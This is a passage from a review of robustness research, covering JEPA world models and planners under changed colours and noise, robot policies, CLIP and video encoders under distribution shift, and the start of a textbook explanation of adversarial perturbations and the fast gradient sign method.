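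Much of LeWAM's advantage on PushT seems to come from its proposals. When Fu and colleagues switched them off and used CEM with LeWAM's predictor, success was comparable to LeWorldModel's on PushT and higher on Cube. A linear probe predicted the state of the PushT block slightly better from LeWorldModel's embedding than from LeWAM's, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 against 0.90, although LeWAM was the better planner.

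On physical robots, Fu and colleagues had LeWAM carry out its proposed actions directly, without planning. It succeeded in 30 of 90 trials over three tasks, compared with 26 for $\pi_{0.5}$, a large pretrained robot policy, and 35 for Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method. These trials show that the learned actions are usable outside simulation, but they did not test planning there. Fu and colleagues leave testing with unfamiliar objects and camera viewpoints to future work.

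*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) presents a different model, also called LeWAM. It reports that the model's embeddings leave out visual features that don't affect the dynamics of the task. Repainting a table, for example, should not affect a planner that uses such embeddings. However, the paper leaves real-world data, which contains many of these irrelevant features, to future work.

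### PushT with one thing changed

Maes and colleagues tested this kind of robustness by changing one property of PushT at a time. With nothing changed, LeWorldModel succeeded in 50.8% of episodes and DINO-WM in 20.0%, far below the 94% and 92% they report elsewhere in the study. The scores differ because the start and goal frames for the lower figures came from recordings of an agent acting at random, while those for the higher figures came from recordings of an expert, like the recordings used for training. In both cases, the goal was 25 steps after the start.

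Unfamiliar situations alone therefore lowered LeWorldModel's score by 43 percentage points, PLDM's by 27 and DINO-WM's by 72, with no colours changed. The predictor is a likely cause of DINO-WM's drop, since the predictor learned only from expert behaviour, while the encoder never trained on PushT. The effect of a changed property must be measured from these lower baselines, as in this table, where "canvas" means the background.

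| What changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the canvas | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the agent | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Colour of the block | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Colour of the fixed T | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Size of the agent | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Size of the fixed T | 26% | 18% | 14% |
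| Shape of the agent | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Shape of the block | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Angle of the agent | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| Angle of the fixed T | 20% | 24% | 12% |
| Position of the fixed T | 32% | 18% | 4% |
| Velocity of the agent | 16% | 16% | 14% |

Some of these changes affect the physics of the task. For example, a block with a new shape responds differently to a push, so a model that wasn't trained on that shape understandably might fail. Changing the canvas colour doesn't affect the physics, but it caused the largest drop in performance for both LeWorldModel and PLDM. The canvas was always white in the expert videos.

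Changing the agent's shape did not lower PLDM's success rate, which was 52%, but it halved LeWorldModel's. PLDM was not robust to all changes in the agent's appearance, since its success rate fell to 8% when the agent's colour changed. The two models have the same architecture but different training losses, and the study doesn't establish why the shape change didn't hurt PLDM's performance.

DINO-WM's success rate fell little when colours changed, except when the canvas changed colour. This could mean that an encoder trained on varied photographs handles colour better, but the success rate was only 20% to begin with, so it could not fall far. Small differences in the table may also be noise. All the scores with a changed property are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 episodes per score, and with 50 episodes a success rate of 20% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

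Maes and colleagues then varied the canvas colour continuously for LeWorldModel. Success stayed high on pale and green canvases but collapsed on strong reds, blues and purples. Green is the colour of the fixed T, so it had at least appeared in training. Maes and colleagues suggest that the model relies on particular contrasts between background and foreground rather than on the geometry of the task. In another test, they scattered distracting squares over the frame, and the models' performance held up with a few squares but fell quickly as more were added.

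These failures are hard to spot in advance from prediction errors. Maes and colleagues compared the errors of successful and failed plans in four conditions, with 256 episodes in each: expert recordings from the training set, expert recordings held out from it, random behaviour, and random behaviour with every property altered. The average error rose from one condition to the next, but within each condition the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, for both LeWorldModel and PLDM.

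They conclude that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the prediction error, are the main cause of failure. The overlap itself supports a narrower conclusion, that average error is a poor warning sign. Planning depends on the predictor ranking candidate sequences correctly, and large errors can leave that ranking unchanged while small ones can reverse it.

### From a changed pixel to a changed plan

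In the example with six sequences, suppose that new paint makes the encoder place the block at 0.4 instead of 0. The goal picture was taken before the change, so its embedding stays at 2. Every predicted end moves up by 0.4. Sequence B now has a cost of 0 and D still has 0.04, so B replaces D as the best. F overshoots further, raising its cost to 1.69, while C's cost falls to 1.44, so C replaces F among the elites. The mean actions become 0.5 and 0.77, which would move the real block to about 1.27, compared with 2.1 before.

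Later rounds would bring the predicted end to 2 and the real block to 1.6. A new observation doesn't correct the mistake, because the encoder outputs 2.0 when the block is at 1.6, so the cost is zero and the arm stops short of the goal. A new goal picture taken after the painting would cancel the shift in this example, because both embeddings would move by the same amount. A real encoder may shift them by different amounts.

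Not every shift does harm. Let $x_j$ be the predicted end of sequence $j$, $g$ the goal's embedding and $\delta$ a shift that the paint adds to every predicted end. The new cost is

$$\lVert x_j + \delta - g \rVert^2 = \lVert x_j - g \rVert^2 + 2\,\delta \cdot (x_j - g) + \lVert \delta \rVert^2 .$$

The last term is the same for every sequence, so it can't affect their order. The middle term affects the order only if $\delta$ points partly in a direction along which the actions move the embedding. A model can therefore record the table's colour and still plan correctly, as long as colour has its own direction and the predictor keeps it separate from the block. This also helps explain why average prediction error is such a poor guide to success, since a small error in the block's direction can change the plan while a large one in the colour direction doesn't.

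Measuring the shift at the encoder is not enough to predict its size later in the rollout, because real predictors are nonlinear and the shift can grow or shrink at each step. A shift of 0.4 would become 0.86 after eight steps if each step enlarged it by 10%, and 0.17 if each step reduced it by 10%.

An, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency*, measure it along the whole rollout. They take a short run of clean frames and a perturbed copy, apply the same actions to both, and compare the predicted embeddings $\hat z_k$ and $\tilde z_k$ after each step $k$:

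$$\mathrm{ACPC} = \left( \frac{1}{H} \sum_{k=1}^{H} \lVert \hat z_k - \tilde z_k \rVert^2 \right)^{1/2}.$$

The name stands for action-conditioned predictive consistency, and a low value means the perturbation hardly affects the predictions. By the triangle inequality, the perturbation changes the prediction error by at most this value, when the error is measured in the same way against the real future. The measure doesn't assess accuracy, because two rollouts can match and both be wrong.

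An and colleagues derive a similar limit for the planner's costs. If a perturbation moves the predicted end of sequence $j$ from $x_j$ to $\tilde x_j$, a distance of $r_j$, its cost changes by at most

$$b_j = r_j \big( \lVert x_j - g \rVert + \lVert \tilde x_j - g \rVert \big).$$

This follows from writing a difference of two squares as a product. The best sequence is safe from a rival if its lead exceeds the sum of their two limits. In the example, D leads B by 0.12 and each has a limit of $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, so D would need a lead of more than 0.32 to be safe, and B does overtake it. Given the same random draws, CEM returns the same plan if the perturbation doesn't change the elites in any round. Once one elite changes, as when F replaced C, the later rounds sample different sequences and CEM is no longer guaranteed to return the same plan.

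An and colleagues measured how far noise spreads embeddings by making 18 noisy copies of each of 128 short histories from PushT. They divided the spread of the copies by the distance to the nearest other history. In an ordinary LeWorldModel, the median ratio was 1.41 at the encoder and 1.86 after eight predicted steps, so noise typically moved an embedding further than a real difference between two histories did, and prediction made the overlap worse. Adding noise of this strength to the observed frames, while keeping the goal image clean, lowered LeWorldModel's success rate by 74.6 percentage points on PushT, 41.0 on Reacher, 25.9 on TwoRoom and 22.1 on Cube.

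They then tested whether they could use the measure to forecast the change in prediction error that noise would cause on new trajectories. The baseline forecast used the noise level, the shift at the encoder and the divergence after one step. Adding the eight-step measure cut the forecast's average error by 55.9%. Most of that gain disappeared when the rollouts used zeroed, shuffled or borrowed actions. The harm from a perturbation thus depends on what the robot does next, so comparing two encoded frames isn't enough to measure it.

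The measure was less informative about plans. When noise made CEM choose a different plan, adding the five-step measure gave a 15.2% lower error when forecasting the extra cost. That cost comes from the model's predictions on clean frames, so the result doesn't show how much worse the robot would actually do.

A collapsed encoder would easily pass this test because it gives every input the same embedding. An and colleagues therefore use two summaries of a trained model. To calculate the invariance radius, they divide the measure for each history by the distance the embedding typically moves in one step, then take the 90th percentile over many histories. The separation rate is the share of histories whose rollout stays farther than this radius, plus a small margin, from the rollout of a nearby but different state. When they trained LeWorldModel on TwoRoom without SIGReg, the radius fell to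 0.048, the best value in that comparison, but clean success was only 33.3%. The collapse was visible in the separation rate, which was 0.066, compared with at least 0.967 for the models trained with SIGReg.

The two summaries also help choose between models. An and colleagues compared ordinary LeWorldModels with versions trained on noisy frames. In 22 of 24 comparisons under blur or reduced resolution, a combined score correctly indicated whether the noise-trained version met their standard for improvement. The score ranks models for one kind of perturbation but does not certify any of them. It also requires a clean copy of every perturbed frame, which is available in the laboratory but not to a robot with a dirty lens.

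### Robot policies that predict without searching

A robot can also use predicted embeddings without comparing candidate plans. *V-JEPA Policy* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built on the frozen video encoder V-JEPA 2.1. A predictor forecasts the embeddings of future frames from the current view, the robot's joint state and a written instruction. A second network turns the predictor's internal activity into actions, using the same noise-to-action method as LeWAM. Both networks learn from demonstrations. The predictor forecasts how the scene should develop if the robot carries out the task. It receives no candidate action, so the robot can't use it to compare the results of pushing left and pushing right.

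Zhang and colleagues tested the policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and on LIBERO-Plus, which adds distribution shifts.

| Training | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task demonstrations | 97.25% | 79.25% |
| The same demonstrations, longer training | | 81.64% |
| Predictor first trained on varied robot videos, then task demonstrations | | 91.50% |

The policy lost 18 points, far less than the planners lost on PushT, but its failure rate still rose from 2.75% to 20.75%. These results don't show that policies are more robust than planners, because this policy has 0.9 billion parameters, about 60 times as many as LeWorldModel, and was tested on different tasks and shifts.

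Comparing the rows shows that longer training on the same demonstrations added little, while pretraining on extra videos helped. Zhang and colleagues took these videos from DROID, a collection of robot recordings, and used them with written instructions but without the recorded actions. The gain must therefore have come through the predictor and not from extra examples of how to move. It could reflect better knowledge of how scenes change, or a wider range of scenes, which would leave fewer test conditions unfamiliar. On two physical tasks that require both arms, the same pretraining raised average success from 45% to 80%.

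Zhang and colleagues also replaced the V-JEPA encoder with others, including some trained to tell images apart and some trained by reconstruction, while keeping the rest of the system and the training budget fixed. V-JEPA gave the best results, and its lead grew under distribution shift. This is some of the more direct evidence that latent prediction produces embeddings a robot can rely on when the scene changes. However, the pretrained encoders also learned from different images and videos, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training loss.

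## Recognition when images and video differ from the training data

When a planner fails after a table is repainted, the cause may be the encoder, the predictor or the search. Recognition tests the encoder more directly. Researchers usually train a small classifier on the encoder's frozen embeddings and compare its accuracy on familiar and changed images. An encoder that recognises familiar images better usually recognises changed ones better too, so higher accuracy on changed images may only reflect better recognition overall.

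### Accuracy beyond the trend

For photographs, the usual familiar test is ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures in 1,000 classes. If we plot each model's accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on a shifted version, models trained on ImageNet fall close to a line. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, measure robustness by the height above this line. With $\beta$ for the trend among existing models, the effective robustness of a new model $f$ is

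$$\mathrm{ER}(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big).$$

Suppose the trend predicts that a model with 75% accuracy on familiar photographs will get 60% on shifted ones. If a new model gets 75% on familiar photographs but 68% on shifted ones, its effective robustness is 8 percentage points.

If the trend rises by 1.2 points for every point of familiar accuracy, it predicts 66% on shifted photographs for a model with 80% familiar accuracy. A model that scores exactly 66% does 6 points better on these photographs than the older models at 60%, but its effective robustness is zero. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) describes such a model as having relative robustness but not effective robustness.

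Effective robustness can also rise when a model gets worse, so it means little without the model's accuracy. Suppose a model that scores 75% on the first test and 60% on the second starts answering half the questions at random. Its scores fall to about 37.5% and 30%. The same trend predicts 15% on the second test for a model that scores 37.5% on the first, so the model's effective robustness rises to 15 points.

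### From texture to CLIP

A shortcut is a rule that works on the usual test but depends on something incidental, such as recognising cows by the grass they stand on. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks trained on ImageNet were biased towards texture, and that a stronger bias towards shape improved their accuracy and robustness. A network that recognises cups by their glaze can do well on photographs but fail on a pencil drawing, which keeps only the outline. In a 2020 review, Geirhos and colleagues discussed the wider problem, which they called shortcut learning.

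Several variants of ImageNet test for such weaknesses:

- **ImageNetV2** repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs.
- **ImageNet-Sketch** contains black-and-white sketches.
- **ImageNet-R** contains art and other renditions of 200 classes.
- **ObjectNet** shows objects against random backgrounds, at random angles and from random viewpoints.
- **ImageNet-A** contains photographs that a standard network, ResNet-50, got wrong.
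- **ImageNet-C** adds corruptions such as noise and blur by computer.

Years of work on training methods brought little progress on some of these tests. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, although people do equally well on both sets. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which lost only about 6. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained with a contrastive loss on 400 million captioned images to give each image and its caption similar embeddings. To classify a photograph without further training ("zero-shot"), CLIP embeds phrases such as "a photo of a cup" and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the image's.

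### What made CLIP robust

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. Fang and colleagues tested the candidates separately.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of training images | Earlier studies trained models on random subsets of the same data | Accuracy changed, effective robustness did not |
| Captions during training | Train a CLIP model and an ordinary classifier on the same 463,622 ImageNet photographs, with the original Flickr captions for CLIP | Both stayed near the same trend |
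| Wording of the phrases at test time | Over 100 experiments with different phrases | Gains came only from lower accuracy, as with random guessing |
| Contrastive loss | Train three image-only methods on ImageNet | Little or no effective robustness |
| Variety of training images | Train on about 15 million varied Flickr images, with almost no use of language | Effective robustness close to that of CLIP trained on the same images |

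For the last test, Fang and colleagues trained an encoder on the images alone, with a contrastive loss. They then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using the class name as a label. The fine-tuned encoder had 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP. They conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its varied training images. Captions help indirectly, by making it possible to train on such images without labelling them by hand.

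Results in *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also fit this account. CLIP models trained on each of six large collections were all robust, while one trained on captioned ImageNet photographs had no effective robustness. Fine-tuning the robust models on ImageNet made them less robust, though they still did better than the trend.

The size of CLIP's advantage depends on which test sets count as familiar. ImageNet is familiar to a network trained on it, but CLIP learned from a much wider range of images. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) therefore predicts shifted accuracy from accuracy on several familiar test sets at once, using a plane instead of a line. By this measure, zero-shot CLIP models have no effective robustness. This result is compatible with Fang and colleagues' finding that CLIP's advantage comes from its training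 data. It suggests that CLIP is familiar with more kinds of image rather than better at handling unfamiliar ones.

### Test images in disguise

ImageNet-Sketch hardly tests how a model handles unfamiliar images if its training set contains sketches. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, a public collection used to train open versions of CLIP, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP also did better on sketches that resembled its training images, recognising up to 69% of those with duplicates in the training data but 35% of those with no close counterpart there.

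To find out how much this explained, they removed every training image that resembled a test sketch more closely than any ImageNet training image did. Formally, for each test image $t$, they kept a training image $x$ only if

$$s(t, x) \le \max_{x' \in \text{ImageNet}} s(t, x'),$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity between embeddings from an existing CLIP model. This removed 8.3 million images out of about 201 million. A CLIP model trained on the rest had 44.8% accuracy on the sketches, down from 50.2%. At its ImageNet accuracy of 68.3%, the trend among ImageNet models predicts only about 14%. Close copies of the test images therefore account for little of the advantage.

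But the filter removes a sketch of a dog only if it looks like a particular test sketch, so many other sketches remain. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimate that at least 6.4% of the images left after similar filtering were renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They labelled 19,000 images from the collection by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and built a training set of 57 million natural images. They also cleaned the test sets, some of which mixed photographs and renditions. The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models, each trained on 57 million images.

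| Training images | Clean natural test sets | Clean rendition test sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so a larger collection of photographs would probably not remove it. Some ability transferred, since 17.8% accuracy is far above chance, and a model trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

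This largely settles the dispute for sketches and paintings, which CLIP recognizes mostly because it trained on such images. It also raises the older concern about texture again, because the labelling rule counted images that preserved fine texture as natural and images with flat or simplified textures as renditions.

The cause is less clear for other shifts. On ImageNet-A, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, the model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as ordinary CLIP. Web photographs may include more odd angles and cluttered backgrounds than ImageNet, but the experiment did not filter images by these features.

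### Newer image encoders

*DINOv3* (2025) presents an encoder trained on images without labels or captions. With a linear probe on its frozen embeddings, it beats its predecessor DINOv2 by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet. Of the encoders compared in the paper, it does best on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, and its results on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet are close to those of the best encoders trained with captions. This supports Fang and colleagues' conclusion that robustness doesn't require language.

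These gains are in accuracy rather than effective robustness, so they may come partly from a generally better encoder. The older test sets are also less informative about models trained on images from across the web. *LAION-C* (2025) introduces a benchmark designed to be out of distribution even for these models.

### Four video encoders

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Melbourne, compares four frozen video encoders of about 300 million parameters each. The main data set, Something-Something v2, has 174 classes of hand and object movements, such as "pushing something from left to right". Each encoder feeds the same kind of classifier, a small network that learns which parts of the embedding to use.

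| Encoder | Training objective | Training data | Accuracy on clean clips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | Latent prediction | Over a million hours of internet video | 71.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Latent prediction | Over a million hours of internet video | 70.1% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixel reconstruction | A mix of public collections | 51.8% |
| VideoPrism | Contrastive matching of video and text, plus masked prediction | 36 million captioned clips and a larger set with weak labels | 29.9% |

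Alrasheed and colleagues tested four encoders under six corruptions, each at three strengths. The corruptions were motion blur, snow, pixelation, impulse noise (random pixels replaced by extreme values), changed brightness and elastic distortion (bending the picture). V-JEPA 2.1 had the highest accuracy at every strength, and at the greatest strength it kept the largest share of its clean accuracy under five of the six corruptions. Elastic distortion reduced all four encoders to less than a tenth of their clean accuracy. Alrasheed and colleagues suggest that latent prediction helps because it discards surface variation.

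However, the clean accuracies differ so much that effective robustness is again in question. The study repeated the test on EGTEA Gaze+, a set of kitchen videos from head-mounted cameras, and added V-JEPA 1, an older model trained on less data. The table gives accuracy averaged over the six corruptions at full strength.

| Encoder | Clean | Corrupted | Points lost | Share kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
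| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79.2% | 62.9% | 16.3 | 79% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74.7% | 56.6% | 18.1 | 76% |
| V-JEPA 1 | 64.3% | 48.9% | 15.4 | 76% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 54.0% | 37.0% | 17.0 | 69% |
| VideoPrism | 34.1% | 14.9% | 19.2 | 44% |

The V-JEPA models kept a larger share of their accuracy, but all five encoders lost a similar number of points. A straight line fitted to the five pairs of scores is within 2 points of them all. Five encoders are too few to establish a trend, and a fair baseline would come from models outside the comparison. Still, these figures provide no evidence that latent prediction makes an encoder more robust to corruption than expected from its accuracy on clean inputs.

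Occlusion provides better evidence. The experimenters moved a grey square across the picture, froze a run of frames, or blanked out up to half of the video in random blocks, each two frames long and 16 pixels square. With half the blocks blanked out, a test called patch dropout, V-JEPA 2.1 fell from 79.2% to 61.1% on the kitchen videos, while VideoMAEv2 fell from 54.0% to 8.8%. Both models had learned by filling in missing patches, V-JEPA 2.1 by predicting embeddings and VideoMAEv2 by predicting pixels, so lack of practice with missing patches can't explain the difference.

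### Stable embeddings and useful embeddings

Researchers often judge robustness by how far a corruption moves the embedding. A common measure is the cosine similarity between the clean embedding $z$ and the corrupted one $\tilde z$:

$$\cos(z, \tilde z) = \frac{z \cdot \tilde z}{\lVert z \rVert\, \lVert \tilde z \rVert}.$$

A similarity of 1 means that the two embeddings point the same way. Under the most severe patch dropout on Something-Something v2, VideoPrism's embeddings kept a similarity above 0.98, but its accuracy was only 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1's embeddings moved more, yet its accuracy was 46.1%. On a similar balanced set of clean clips, VideoPrism's accuracy was 20.6% and V-JEPA 2.1's was 63.6%. VideoPrism therefore kept about an eighth of its accuracy and V-JEPA 2.1 almost three quarters, so VideoPrism's lower starting accuracy doesn't explain its collapse.

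An embedding can barely change under a corruption and still become useless for recognition. Suppose clips of pushing have the embedding (10, 1) and clips of pulling have (10, −1). The cosine similarity between the two is 0.98, so a corruption could move every push to the embedding for a pull, and the embeddings would appear almost unchanged by this measure. If another corruption moves (10, 1) to (1, 1), the similarity between the original and corrupted embeddings drops to 0.77, but a classifier that uses only the second number still gives the right answer.

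Alrasheed and colleagues suggest that VideoPrism's contrastive training brings the embeddings of different views of a concept closer together and removes the details that separate similar actions. A large component shared by all embeddings, like the 10 in the example, could produce the same figures. The similarity between VideoPrism's embeddings of ordinary clips and pure noise stayed above 0.77, which suggests that such a component is partly responsible.

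A robust embedding must move only a little compared with the distances between things the system has to tell apart. An and colleagues' separation rate measures this, but a similarity score alone does not.

### Pretended actions and reversed time

Alrasheed and colleagues tested whether latent prediction loses fine detail, as defenders of reconstruction would expect. They used 1,992 clips in 22 classes of pretended or failed actions, such as "pretending to pick something up". In that class, the hand moves almost as it would in the real action, so the classifier has to detect that the fingers never close on the object. The V-JEPA models, which use latent prediction, beat VideoMAEv2, which uses reconstruction, on nearly every class, and their lead was larger on the classes that depended on small signs of contact.

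This weakens the claim that an encoder must reconstruct pixels to keep such details. However, a smaller model related to VideoMAEv2, fine-tuned on the whole data set, nearly matched the frozen V-JEPA 2 on these clips. An encoder trained by reconstruction can therefore detect contact, at least after further training with labels.

The kitchen videos contain no pretended actions, so the team first substituted actions that differed only in the object, such as taking a plate and taking a cup. Relative to its performance on easier classes, VideoMAEv2 distinguished these actions better than the V-JEPA models did. The team decided that this tested the wrong kind of difficulty and switched to opposite actions on the same object, such as opening and closing a fridge. The V-JEPA models then led with 63 to 68% accuracy, against 57% for VideoMAEv2 and 61% for VideoPrism (guessing gives 50%). The switch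 is reasonable for a test of movement, but the discarded results suggest that training by reconstruction, as in VideoMAEv2, may be better for telling objects apart.

Playing a clip backwards keeps every frame and changes only the order. An encoder that represents the direction of time should now see a push as the opposite movement. The study scores this with

$$\mathrm{DSCS} = r_{\text{sem}} \times (1 - \cos_{\text{rev}}),$$

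where $r_{\text{sem}}$ is the share of changed answers that switch to an opposite action, and $\cos_{\text{rev}}$ is the similarity between the forward and reversed embeddings. On Something-Something v2, the V-JEPA models scored about 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and 9 times as high as VideoPrism.

The second factor is based on cosine similarity, which the study itself shows to be misleading, and it exaggerates V-JEPA 2's lead over VideoPrism. On the kitchen videos, V-JEPA 2 scored $0.771 \times 0.634 = 0.489$ and VideoPrism scored $0.425 \times 0.149 = 0.063$. V-JEPA 2's changed answers switched to an opposite action 1.8 times as often as VideoPrism's, and the second factor accounts for the rest of the nearly eightfold difference. The higher rate of opposite answers is consistent with the way V-JEPA learns to predict what comes next.

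### Planning with the same encoders

Alrasheed and colleagues then built a world model on each frozen encoder. All four models used the same predictor design, with about 3.2 million parameters, and the same CEM planner. The predictors learned from demonstrations of a simulated robot arm opening a drawer and closing a door. A third task, opening a window, was not in their training data. The table gives success rates from 60 episodes per condition, or 40 for the window task.

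| Encoder | Clean | Impulse noise | Snow | Patch dropout | New task, clean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 98.3% | 41.7% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 96.7% | 18.3% | 26.7% | 21.7% | 85.0% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 35.0% | 0% | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| VideoPrism | 31.7% | 3.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 12.5% |

Across the three degraded conditions, V-JEPA 2.1 completed 83 of 180 episodes, V-JEPA 2 completed 40, VideoPrism 12 and VideoMAEv2 1. The two V-JEPA models performed almost equally well on clean input, so clean performance does not explain the difference between them under degradation.

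The weaker encoders' embeddings still contained information about the object's position. On clean frames, a linear probe located the object to within about 18 mm from VideoMAEv2's embedding and 21 mm from VideoPrism's, compared with 10 to 11 mm for the V-JEPA models and 84 mm from raw pixels. V-JEPA 2 was slightly more accurate than V-JEPA 2.1 on this test but planned much worse under degradation, so probing clean frames cannot replace testing on degraded ones.

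A control experiment tested whether planning depended on the learned predictor. With V-JEPA 2.1 and snow in the input, the arm closed the door in 28 of 30 episodes with the trained predictor and in none with a randomly weighted one. With V-JEPA 2 and clean input, it closed the door 28 times with the trained predictor and 27 times with the random one, so success at that task does not measure how good the world model is.

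All 28 of V-JEPA 2.1's successes under snow were door closings, so the best encoder in the study never opened the drawer in that condition. Closing a door takes a rough push, while opening a drawer takes more precision because the gripper has to catch a handle.

The planner also followed intermediate pictures from an expert's successful run and made a new plan every three steps, which is more help than a robot with a single goal picture would have. The help was the same for all encoders, so the comparison is fair, but the success rates would probably be lower without it.

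### Objective or data

The encoders differ in their training objectives, videos, image sizes, clip lengths and training schedules. Separating the effects of these differences would require retraining all the models on the same data. Alrasheed and colleagues therefore say only that their results are consistent with an effect of the objective.

Comparing V-JEPA 2 with V-JEPA 1 helps test one alternative explanation, the volume of data. V-JEPA 1 has the same architecture and objective but was trained on about 2 million clips instead of 22 million.

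| Measure | V-JEPA 1 | V-JEPA 2 | VideoMAEv2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy, Something-Something v2 | 70.3% | 70.1% | 51.8% |
| Clean accuracy, kitchen videos (full test set) | 68.6% | 77.6% | 59.3% |
| Similarity after reversal, kitchen videos | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.565 |
| Share of accuracy kept under corruption, kitchen videos | 87% | 86% | 81% |
| Share of accuracy kept under patch dropout, kitchen videos | 57% | 71% | 54% |

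(The last two rows average over all three strengths.) Training on eleven times as much data barely changed the sensitivity to reversal, which suggests that this sensitivity comes from something the V-JEPA models share. VideoPrism had the most training data but came last on most measures, so more data alone isn't enough to do well on them.

The patch dropout results suggest that the training objective is not the full explanation. Latent prediction had its clearest lead on this test, but V-JEPA 1, which also uses latent prediction, kept hardly more of its accuracy than VideoMAEv2. The planning test did not include V-JEPA 1, so nobody knows whether the planner would have kept working with latent prediction trained on less data.

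The content of the training data matters as well as its volume, as the dispute over CLIP showed. Something-Something v2 made up about 8.4% of V-JEPA 1's training clips and 0.76% of V-JEPA 2's, although without labels. These models had therefore trained on videos similar to those in the main test. The kitchen videos are a better check, and they produced the same ranking.

Fang and colleagues varied the objective while keeping the images fixed, and found that the objective hardly mattered. The Melbourne study kept the encoder size fixed but let both the videos and the objective vary. The two studies don't contradict each other, since static photographs can't train an encoder to represent what happens next. But Fang and colleagues' design is stronger, and a convincing case for latent prediction would require training encoders with each objective on the same collection of videos.

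### Why small world models did worse

LeWorldModel's success rate on PushT collapsed when Maes and colleagues changed the colour of the canvas, while V-JEPA 2.1's planner kept nearly half of its success rate under noise, snow and missing patches. At least three differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

The most obvious explanation is pretraining. LeWorldModel is a small model that learned only from videos of its own task, all with a white canvas. Nothing in that data would teach an encoder to separate the colour of the canvas from the position of the block. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* warns that an embedding that mixes position with colour may do well on narrow tasks but fail when the world changes. The V-JEPA encoders had trained on scenes with many combinations of colour and lighting. But VideoPrism and VideoMAEv2 had also trained on large collections and still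 failed, so broad pretraining may be necessary but not sufficient.

The type of change is a weaker explanation. The Melbourne planning test included no recolouring, so it does not show whether V-JEPA 2.1 would work with a red table. But LeWorldModel also broke down under noise in An and colleagues' tests, so colour is not its only weakness.

The task probably explains much of the difference. Pushing a T-shaped block into place requires accurate contact, as does opening the drawer, which V-JEPA 2.1 never managed under snow. V-JEPA 2.1's planner also had the expert's intermediate images and replanned frequently, unlike LeWorldModel's. Testing V-JEPA 2.1's encoder on PushT with a repainted canvas, using the same planner for both models, would show how much of the gap comes from the encoder.

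## Small changes that flip the output, in images and in text

An adversarial perturbation is designed to fool a particular model, unlike noise, snow or fresh paint, and it can be too faint for a person to see. Rewording a question or adding an irrelevant sentence can also change a language model's answer, even when nobody chose the words to mislead it.

### Why tiny changes add up

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Suppose each lies between 0 and 1, and a classifier scores the image for "cup" by a weighted sum in which every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Image files usually store each value in steps of 1/255. If an attacker moves every value by one step, always in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by

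$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9.$$

Random steps mostly cancel, so they typically move the score by only $\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.01/255 \approx 0.015$. If the score is the log-odds of "cup" and the classifier initially gives "cup" a probability of 95%, the attacker's steps lower that probability to about 5%, while random steps barely change it.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this explanation at a time when others suspected that extreme nonlinearity was to blame. If no value may move by more than $\epsilon$, the most the attacker can change the score is

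$$\epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $m$ is the average size of the $n$ weights. This total grows with the number of pixels, although no single change gets any larger.

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave almost linearly over short distances, because designers choose components that make them easy to train. An attacker can therefore treat the loss $J$ as linear near the image and take a single step,

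$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J\big).$$

Training uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the weights, whereas the attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image.

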